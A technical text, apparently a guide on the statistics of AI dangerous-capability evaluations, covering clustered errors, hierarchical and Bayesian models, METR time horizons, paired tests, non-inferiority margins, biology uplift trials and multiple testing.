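The design effect formula works best when all groups are the same size. A clustered standard error handles groups of any size and does not need a separate estimate of ρ. If s is the score on one trial, s̄ the overall average and N the total number of trials, it is

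√( Σ over clusters of [Σ within the cluster of (s − s̄)]² ) / N.

The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each total and sums the squares. In the example, every attempt at a task that the model always solves is 0.5 above the average. Ten such attempts add up to 5, which squares to 25. Tasks that the model never solves also contribute 25 each. For the 20 mixed tasks, the differences mostly cancel, so each task contributes about 2.5 after squaring. The sum is 550, and dividing its square root by the 400 attempts gives the same 5.9 points as before.

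Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three public benchmarks, using real results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics question in several languages. The last column follows from Miller's ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
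| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information. An evaluator could not have known this from the number of questions or the number of passages alone.

The evaluator also has to choose the right clusters. Suppose the 40 attack tasks come from 8 families of 5, such as five variants of the same web server, and half of the variance between tasks is variance between families. The standard error then rises to 9.8 points, and the 400 attempts provide about as much information as 26 independent trials. Clustering by family accounts for both the shared family and the repeated attempts, whereas clustering by task accounts only for the repeated attempts. In general, the clusters should be the largest groups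 whose members have something in common that a new sample would not share.

With 8 clusters, however, the standard error is only a rough estimate. A common correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution. Here the larger multiplier is 2.36, which widens the interval to between 27% and 73%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered evaluations with up to 100 questions and found that the usual clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. If a model fails every attempt, the clustered standard error is zero, as is the ordinary one.

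In their simulations, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw several thousand pairs of values from the prior. Each pair consists of an overall success rate and a number d that controls how alike the tasks are.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed number of successes on every task would be, and multiply these probabilities together.
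3. Resample the pairs in proportion to the results. The middle 95% of the success rates is the interval.

As in their simpler simulation, the Bayesian method had an advantage because the data matched its prior. The prior for d also assumes strong clustering. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), and the prior probability that ρ is below 0.1 is only about 1 in 8,000. Assuming strong clustering is reasonable for repeated attempts by an agent. For loosely related prompts, it would make the interval too wide when data are scarce, but that is the safer mistake when the aim is to rule out a danger.

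### Hierarchical models

The beta-binomial is a simple hierarchical model, one that describes attempts as nested within tasks and tasks as drawn from a wider population. The logistic mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend for the US standards institute work in a similar way but can also include other information, such as the topic of a task. In its simplest form, such a model has three parts:

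- Each AI model has an ability, a, and each task has a difficulty, b.
- The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal a − b. If a task's difficulty equals the model's ability, the success rate is 50%. If it is 2.2 higher, the rate is 10%.
- The difficulties follow a normal distribution, whose spread the software estimates from the data.

To estimate a model's success rate on new tasks, the evaluator averages over the whole distribution of difficulties. Converting the fitted ability straight into a percentage gives the success rate on a task of average difficulty, which can be very different. If that rate is 10% and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the average success rate is about 20%, because the easier tasks raise the average more than the harder ones lower it.

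When several language models answer the same questions, as 22 did in Keller and colleagues' data, each model's results help to estimate how hard the questions are for the others. The fitted statistical model also shows whether more questions or more attempts at each question would help most. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of logic and table-reading questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question and less between attempts at the same question, so adding questions would help more there, while repeated attempts would be more useful on the logic questions.

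*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software from AISI for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. The framework can nest attempts within tasks, tasks within topics and topics within domains. The software estimates all the levels together and moves each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, especially if the group has few data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

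One of Luettgau and colleagues' datasets covers four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about 10 attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fit this pattern poorly, even with a separate effect for each task, and a beta-binomial model predicted the data better. They therefore recommend the beta-binomial for agent evaluations. The dataset contains 11,650 observations and their other main example has thousands, so these examples do not show how accurate the intervals are in an evaluation with only 20 data points.

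The framework can also change the estimand without the reader noticing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding questions and 84% on reasoning questions, and the dataset had five times as many reasoning questions. Its average over all questions was 78%, but HiBayES estimated its overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. Giving each domain equal weight may well be the better choice, but an evaluator can do that without a hierarchical model and should report the weighting whether or not they use one.

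### Checking the assumptions

Hierarchical models get narrower intervals partly by assuming more, and an evaluator can test some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are like random draws from one population | The developer chose tasks that are easy to grade | Compare with tasks that someone else built |
| Difficulties follow the assumed distribution | The model always passes or always fails most tasks | Simulate results from the fitted model and compare the number of such tasks with the real number |
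| All AI models find the same tasks hard | A new model has an unusual skill | Look for tasks on which it does much better than predicted |
| The prior has little influence | There are few tasks or domains | Simulate results from the prior alone, then refit with a wider prior |

Luettgau and colleagues also describe checks on the computation. The software explores the possible values in several separate runs, called chains, which should agree. R-hat, a statistic that compares the chains, should be close to 1. Passing these checks means the software has solved the equations properly, but the equations can still describe the tasks badly.

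### When partial pooling hides a real outlier

Partial pooling can be dangerous if a model is unusually good at one kind of attack. Suppose an evaluator tests eight kinds, with 10 trials of each. Results from the first seven suggest that success rates vary around 10%, following a Beta(1, 9) distribution. On the eighth kind, the model succeeds in 6 of 10 trials.

Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 10 trials on one kind of task, and partial pooling gives its results on other kinds the same weight as 10 more trials with 1 success. The estimated success rate is then (6 + 1)/(10 + 10) = 35%, and the probability that the true rate exceeds a threshold of 50% is 8%. With a uniform prior and no pooling, that probability is 73%.

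The lower estimate may be right. The highest of eight small samples is often high by luck, and pooling corrects for that if the eight kinds of attack are similar. But AI models have very uneven abilities, and one strong skill may be all an attacker needs. More data would show which estimate is closer. If the model went on to succeed in 60 of 100 trials, the pooled estimate would rise to 55%.

Pooling also makes it easier to clear a model. After 10 trials of one kind of attack with no successes, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 26%. Pooling with the same seven kinds lowers the bound to 15%, but the reduction comes from evidence about other kinds of attack.

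The prior can make this effect much stronger. In their two-domain example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which domains typically differ from their common average by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points for a rate near 50%. They had thousands of questions, so this prior had little influence on the results. With 10 trials per domain, it would make the estimates for even very different domains almost equal. For a dangerous capability, an evaluator should therefore report the unpooled result for each domain alongside the pooled one, and should not use a pooled estimate to rule out the capability in a domain where that domain's own trials are inconclusive.

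### Resampling task families

METR's estimates of time horizons show how wide an interval becomes when it accounts for the choice of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of different lengths and fits a logistic curve that relates success rate to task length.

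METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page based on METR's data, describes this as resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The computer draws families at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each task in the same way, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the time horizons forms the interval. If a model's estimate depends on one family of long tasks, the horizon drops whenever the draw leaves that family out, which makes the interval wide, whereas resampling only the attempts would not reveal this dependence.

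In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few tasks left that the model reliably failed, so the data could hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. If a policy required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the estimate would be less than a third of the threshold, but the evaluation could not rule out that the model had reached it. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

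More tasks help narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take 8 hours or longer, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, METR (2026) reported in March that the limited selection of tasks often left estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

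Some errors affect all the tasks, so resampling cannot reveal them. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But if the people who did the tasks were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

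METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without that assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

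## Comparing two models, or people with and without a model

Many safety claims compare a new model with an old one, or people who have a model with people who don't. A comparison usually takes more trials than showing that a single rate is below a threshold, because both sides have sampling error. Running both models on the same tasks can recover much of the lost precision. It is harder to test the same people on a task with and without a model, because they learn from the task the first time they do it, so uplift studies usually need two separate groups.

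### Two models on the same tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs an old and a new model once on each of 100 attack tasks.

| | Old model succeeds | Old model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model succeeds | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| New model fails | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The new model's success rate is 11 points higher. If the evaluator treats the two rates as coming from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

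√(0.48 × 0.52 / 100 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

and the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 24.6 points. On this analysis the models might be equally capable.

A paired analysis starts from the difference on each task, which is 1 if only the new model succeeds, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.11. The variance of the differences is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, minus the square of the average, so the standard error is

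√((0.25 − 0.11²) / 100) ≈ 0.049.

The interval is now 1.4 to 20.6 points, which excludes zero. The data are the same, but subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others for both models.

The gain depends on r, the correlation between the two models' scores:

paired SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction r. In the example r is 0.51, so pairing reduces the variance about as much as doubling the number of tasks would. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance, because models tend to do badly on the same questions, but understates it in a worked example. With a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/12, which is a reduction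 of a half instead of a third. With the corrected variance, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 727 questions, not the published 969.

Making several attempts at each question also lets the test detect smaller differences. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 pass-or-fail questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7 (using the corrected variance).

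An outsider can do a paired analysis only if the developer publishes the result for each task. With only total scores, they have to use the unpaired interval, which is wider.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results. It ignores the tasks on which the models agree, since these carry no information about which is better. In the example, the models disagree on 25 tasks. If they were equally capable, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The new model won 18 of the 25, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is

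2 × Σ C(25, i) × 0.5²⁵ for i = 0 to 7 ≈ 4.3%.

The unpaired test gives a p-value of 11%.

When there are many disagreements, evaluators often use an approximation. If b is the number of tasks that only the first model solves and c is the number that only the second solves, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which they compare with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here it is 10²/25 = 4.0, with a p-value of 4.6%. The Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the approximation above. There is little reason to approximate, because the exact test is just as easy to run.

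The power of the test depends on the number of disagreements, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle authorisation, has 45 paired scenarios. With that number, a two-sided exact test at the 5% level needs these results:

| Scenarios on which the results differ | Least uneven split that is significant | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|
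| 5 | None | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 13 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 18 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 22 points |

Two models that disagree on only five scenarios can never differ significantly, even if all five favour the same model.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compares 500 pairs of runs, five on each of 100 programming tasks, and warns that pairs from the same task violate this assumption. It therefore also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. Another solution is to apply the clustered standard error to the differences within pairs instead of the scores.

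When tasks are graded with partial credit, evaluators can use a permutation test instead of McNemar's test. Suppose two models each write attack plans for six scenarios, and graders score the plans out of 100. The new model scores higher by 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 points on five of them and lower by 5 on the sixth, so the differences add up to 70. If the models were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, and three of them give a total of 70 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 3/64, or 4.7%. For larger samples, software checks a random selection of sign patterns instead of all of them.

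### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a developer claims that new safety training has halved a model's harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%. If the evaluator tests the two versions on separate sets of prompts, the sample-size formula given earlier for uplift studies applies here too. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of prompts needed for each version is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679.

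Kaur reports the same figure, and 4,670 for a two-sided test. The number grows quickly as the rates fall.

| Fall in harm rate | Prompts per model, 80% power | Prompts per model, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 341 | 596 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 | 6,440 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,065 | 64,880 |

Across the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed, the power to detect a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%. Most of these suites could rule out a harm rate of 1% if the model gave no harmful responses, so a suite can be large enough to show that the rate is low but far too small to show that it has fallen.

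Using the same prompts for both versions would reduce the number needed, but how much depends on why the harmful outputs occur. In the best case, every prompt that still produces a harmful output after training also did so before, and the evaluator needs only about 1,340 prompts for McNemar's test. If harmful outputs occur almost at random, whatever the prompt, the correlation between the two versions' results is close to zero and the evaluator still needs nearly 3,700.

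Past data can also reduce the number of prompts needed. If the developer has tested the old version so heavily that its rate is known almost exactly, the evaluator needs about 1,990 prompts for the new version and none for the old. This works only if the prompts, tools and grading have stayed the same. A better grader could find more harmful outputs and make a safer model look worse.

### "No more dangerous than its predecessor"

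Developers often argue that a release is safe because it is no more dangerous than a model already in use. Statistically, this is a claim of non-inferiority, and testing it requires a margin, which is the largest increase in the harm rate that would be acceptable. If both models have a harm rate of 1% and the margin is half a percentage point, the evaluator needs about 4,900 prompts per model for 80% power.

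Even a properly tested claim can mislead if each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the first model has a harm rate of 1% and the margin allows each release to raise it by up to half a percentage point. The next ten releases could all stay within the margin, and the last could have a rate of 6%. Similarly, if the margin is a ratio and each model may be up to 1.2 times as dangerous as its predecessor, ten releases allow a 6.2-fold increase. Medical researchers call this problem biocreep, where successive drugs are each slightly worse than the last. It may be more serious for AI capabilities because developers are trying to make each model more capable, so the differences will tend to add up rather than cancel out.

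Testing errors also accumulate. If each of ten new models is exactly at the margin and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The obvious solution is to compare every release with the same reference model, or directly with the policy's threshold, so that the total allowed increase stays at half a point however many models follow. But the evaluator then needs more prompts as models approach the limit. If a new model is already three-quarters of the way there, the gap left to detect is a quarter as large, and the test needs more than 16 times as many prompts as for a model identical to the reference. The evaluator also has to rerun the reference model with current prompts and tools, because better elicitation might raise its score too.

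### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a novice could use such help from a model to carry out laboratory work successfully. Most earlier trials, including OpenAI's study of GPT-4, had tested written plans or information gathering.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.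 The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The study used five tasks with harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before assessing them, so the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main analysis kept everyone in their assigned group, including 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if, for example, struggling participants were more likely to quit in one group than in the other.

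The counts below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76) | With AI (77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
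| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits comparisons of two groups with few successes. Nine people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, those nine would be a random draw from the 153 participants, and the probability that k of them were in the AI group would be

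C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) / C(153, 9).

Adding this up for k = 4 to 9 gives 0.759, so a result at least this favourable to AI would happen by chance about three times in four. With nine successes in total, the result would have been significant only if at least eight had been in the AI group.

Hong and colleagues had planned to use a z-test, which relies on the normal approximation. They changed to Fisher's test after they saw how few people had succeeded, but before they learned which group anyone was in. At that stage they also lowered the standard for success in virus production, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. Changes like these are much less worrying when the people making them can't tell which group will benefit. The z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64, so the choice of test did not change the conclusion.

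### How the trial lost its power

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed these success rates:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% |

Multiplying the three rates would give only 13% and 31%. The assumed totals are higher because people who succeed at cell culture are also more likely to succeed at virus production. The required number of people per group, for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, is

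[1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. This is a slightly more careful version of the earlier formula. It uses p̄ in the first term because the null hypothesis is that both groups have the same rate. With 18.8% and 40.4%, it gives

(1.062 + 0.804)² / 0.216² ≈ 75.

The trial enrolled that many, but only 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks, about a third of the assumed rate. The same formula gives the number of people the trial would have needed under other assumptions.

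| Success rate without and with AI | Basis | People per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | Original plan | 75 |
| 12.0% and 27.0% | Survey of experts and skilled forecasters | 118 |
| 6.6% and 14.1% | Actual control rate, planned ratio | about 280 |
| 6.6% and 12.3% | Actual control rate, odds doubled | about 440 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, a rate of 17%, for a significant result.

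Cloning and virus production were much harder than the planners expected. Cell culture was about as easy for the control group as they had assumed, and easier than they had thought likely for a task that people usually learn from a mentor. A small pilot can't prevent such mistakes because it gives only a rough estimate of a low success rate. If one of ten participants succeeds, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. A safer plan would let the evaluator enrol more people if the combined success rate of both groups turned out to be low. Checking only the combined rate has little effect on the false-alarm rate, because it doesn't show whether AI is helping.

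### What the trial rules out

The interval for the main endpoint, 0.24 to 2.62, excludes a fivefold increase in novices' chance of completing the core tasks, but not a doubling or a halving. In absolute terms, the completion rate could be from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher.

Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an uplift has to be to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The trial provides good evidence against a fivefold uplift for the models and people it tested, but little evidence about smaller effects.

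After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks. The model allowed for differences in skill between participants and used partial pooling across tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. The main endpoint's interval has the same upper limit only by coincidence, because the two intervals describe different quantities.

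The statistical model also changed the estimate for the core tasks, from an observed ratio of 0.79, in favour of the control group, to 1.32, in favour of AI. Results from the separate tasks, where more people succeeded, outweighed the result from the nine people who completed all three. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all the tasks. If cloning is the bottleneck and AI doesn't help with it, the statistical model overestimates how much AI helps. There is some support for this explanation in participants' chat logs, where the AI models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for cloning. The estimate for a new task is also an extrapolation from only five tasks.

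The trial can't show what a more skilled user could have done with the same models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are well over a year old.

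### Novices working at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people can do at a computer. Novices answered biology questions or completed coding and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several AI models and others with only the internet. The study had two groups of participants:

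- Ten people without a science or engineering background answered short-answer and multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI.
- Forty-seven people with a technical background did longer coding and design tasks from two other benchmarks. Most did one task, in one condition, which the researchers assigned at random.

Participants with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. They scored 27.7% on a test of practical virology, compared with 5.1% for the control group, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 10.4%. The exception was a long virology design task, on which they scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to search the literature.

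Overall, novices' accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the success rates. The gap is small when success is rare and can be very large when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4 but the success rate by only 1.6. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure as "4.16 times more accurate". An evaluator who compared 4.16 with a policy threshold for the ratio of success rates would overstate the uplift.

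The review contrasts this result with the Active Site trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The odds ratio for Active Site's main endpoint is about 0.78, and if both intervals are correct, the difference between the two results has a p-value of about 2%. But the studies also differed in their participants, the time allowed and the difficulty of the tasks.

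In the same study, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90 minutes or more on most of the benchmarks. The AI models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. A low uplift result can therefore mean that people are using a capable model badly, and they may learn to use it better.

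### People and questions as units of analysis

In the Active Site trial, each participant contributed one result to the main endpoint, so the sample size was the number of participants. The computer-based study is more complicated because each result depends on both a person and a question.

| Part of the study | People | Questions or tasks | People per question or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer and multiple-choice questions | 10 | 206 | 1 or 2 |
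| Coding and design tasks | 47 | 4 | 15 |

The first part produced nearly 400 answers, but it would be wrong to treat them as 400 independent trials. Some people are better than others at using AI, and each person's skill affects all of their answers. The variance of the average gain from AI has three parts:

variance of the gain between people / number of people + variance of the gain between questions / number of questions + remaining noise / number of answers.

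Suppose the true gain from using a model varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten people, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 points to the average gain, and asking each person more questions would not reduce it. Having each person work both with and without the model removes the effect of differences in general ability, but not of differences in how much the model helps.

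The second part has too few tasks. On one coding task, people with AI scored 61 points higher than those without it. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero, and on the virology design task the AI group did slightly worse. If gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, four tasks leave a standard error of 15 points in the estimated average gain for tasks of this kind, however many people take part.

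Even the 61-point gain comes from only 15 participants. The scores of 77.8% and 16.7% are consistent with 7 of 9 people succeeding in one group and 1 of 6 in the other. If each person either passed or failed, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 3.5%. This is fairly good evidence that AI helped with this task, but not that it helped by as much as 61 points.

A mixed model can estimate all these sources of variation together, but it needs separate terms for each person's ability, each question's difficulty, and how much the effect of AI varies between people and between questions. Leaving out the terms for variation in the effect of AI can make the interval much too narrow. Zhang and colleagues describe a model with most of these terms for their analysis of how participants wrote, but they don't describe the model behind the 4.16 figure. Readers therefore can't tell whether the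 interval for that figure accounts for having only ten people in the first part.

The evaluator can also do a simple check without a statistical model, by calculating each person's accuracy with and without AI and analysing the ten differences. If AI made no difference, the chance that all ten people would do better with it is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at least nine would is about 1%. The evaluator can then do the same for each question. If the effect is clear in both analyses, it probably doesn't depend on a few unusual people or questions.

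A participant who alternates between conditions may learn something from AI on one question and use it on the next, without AI, which would make the measured uplift too small. This problem does not arise with AI models. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and could stop when they felt they were making no progress. If they gave up sooner without AI, the measured uplift would be too large. Randomizing the order would balance the effects of practice and fatigue across conditions, but it would not solve either of these problems.

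### Completion and partial progress

When few people finish a task, a pass-or-fail endpoint discards most of the information about how far they got. Active Site divided four of its tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on all of them except the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend.

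The results on the 22 steps depend on each other, because nobody can reach the fifth step without passing the first four, and the same people took part in all four tasks. A group that started with a few more determined people could be ahead at nearly every step. The split of 21 to 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, like coin tosses, in which case it would be overwhelming.

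Hong and colleagues instead used ordinal regression, which gives each participant one result per task: the furthest step they reached. For every step, the model assumes that

log-odds of getting at least that far = a constant for the step + β × (1 with AI, 0 without).

exp(β) is the odds ratio for getting further with AI than without it, and it is assumed to be the same at every step. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks, and even 96% is only moderate evidence of an effect.

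The gain in power from a graded endpoint can be large. For two equal groups and a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the total number of people needed is approximately

12 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σ pₖ³)],

where OR is the odds ratio to detect and pₖ is the share of all participants who end at stage k. With five equally common stages, detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 110 people per group. With a pass-or-fail endpoint and the success rates in the Active Site trial, it takes more than 400.

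Time to success is another graded measure. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole period. The difference in the share of people who eventually succeeded was not quite significant.

However, these measures change the question being tested. Policy on biological weapons depends on whether people can complete the whole process, and AI could help them start without helping them finish. The cloning results fit this pattern, since more of the AI group reached each earlier step but slightly fewer completed the task. An ordinal model that assumes the same benefit at every step would average over this difference and could show an overall benefit. Before relying on such a model, the evaluator should compare the groups at each step, especially the last.

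Partial progress is most useful as an early warning. If AI already helps more people reach the last step, a slightly better model or a few more weeks might enable them to complete it. A trial can keep completion as its main endpoint and specify in advance a graded measure of progress as its second, with a separate rule for when the result should lead to further testing. If the result on the main endpoint is inconclusive, the graded measure should not be used to clear the model, because a model could help little with the early steps and a great deal with the last one.

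## Testing several capabilities at once

Evaluators usually test a new model for several dangerous capabilities, such as network attacks, virology and AI research. Each test adds another chance of an error. Whether the evaluator should correct for this depends on how the policy combines the results.

### One alarm, or a full set of clearances

Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards if any one of ten independent tests finds a model significantly above its threshold. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. A model exactly at the threshold in every capability then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. To reduce this to 5%, the evaluator has to run each test at a level of about 0.5%. A test planned for 80% power at the 5% level has only about 46% power at 0.5%, and restoring 80% power takes about 90% more trials.

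Now suppose the policy clears a model only if every test rules out a dangerous rate. A model that is over the threshold in just one capability is cleared only if it passes that test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, and also passes the other nine. The overall false-clearance rate therefore cannot exceed 5%, however many tests there are and however closely they are related. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products that must meet several standards, using upholstery fabric as the example. The false-clearance rate is highest when a product just misses one standard and easily meets all the others.

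This rule needs no correction, but it often fails safe models. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a safe model passes them all only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. A model with a tenth of the permitted rate passes the 299-trial plan described earlier, which allows no events, 74% of the time, but it would pass ten such tests only 5% of the time. With 628 trials per capability and up to two events allowed in each test, it would pass all ten 77% of the time.

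The evaluator therefore has to adjust the power of the tests instead of their significance level, as *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends for product experiments. A simple way is to divide the acceptable chance of failing a safe model by the number of tests. If that chance is 20% and there are ten tests, each test can have a 2% chance of failing a safe model. Each test then needs 98% power, which takes about 2.2 times as many trials as 80% power.

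Some statisticians would relax the tests instead. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, point out that if a drug affects neither of two independent outcomes, two tests at the 2.5% level will both wrongly find an effect only 0.06% of the time. Testing each at 15.8% would raise that rate to 2.5%. In the guidance they were commenting on, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects raising the levels in this way because each effect matters in its own right.

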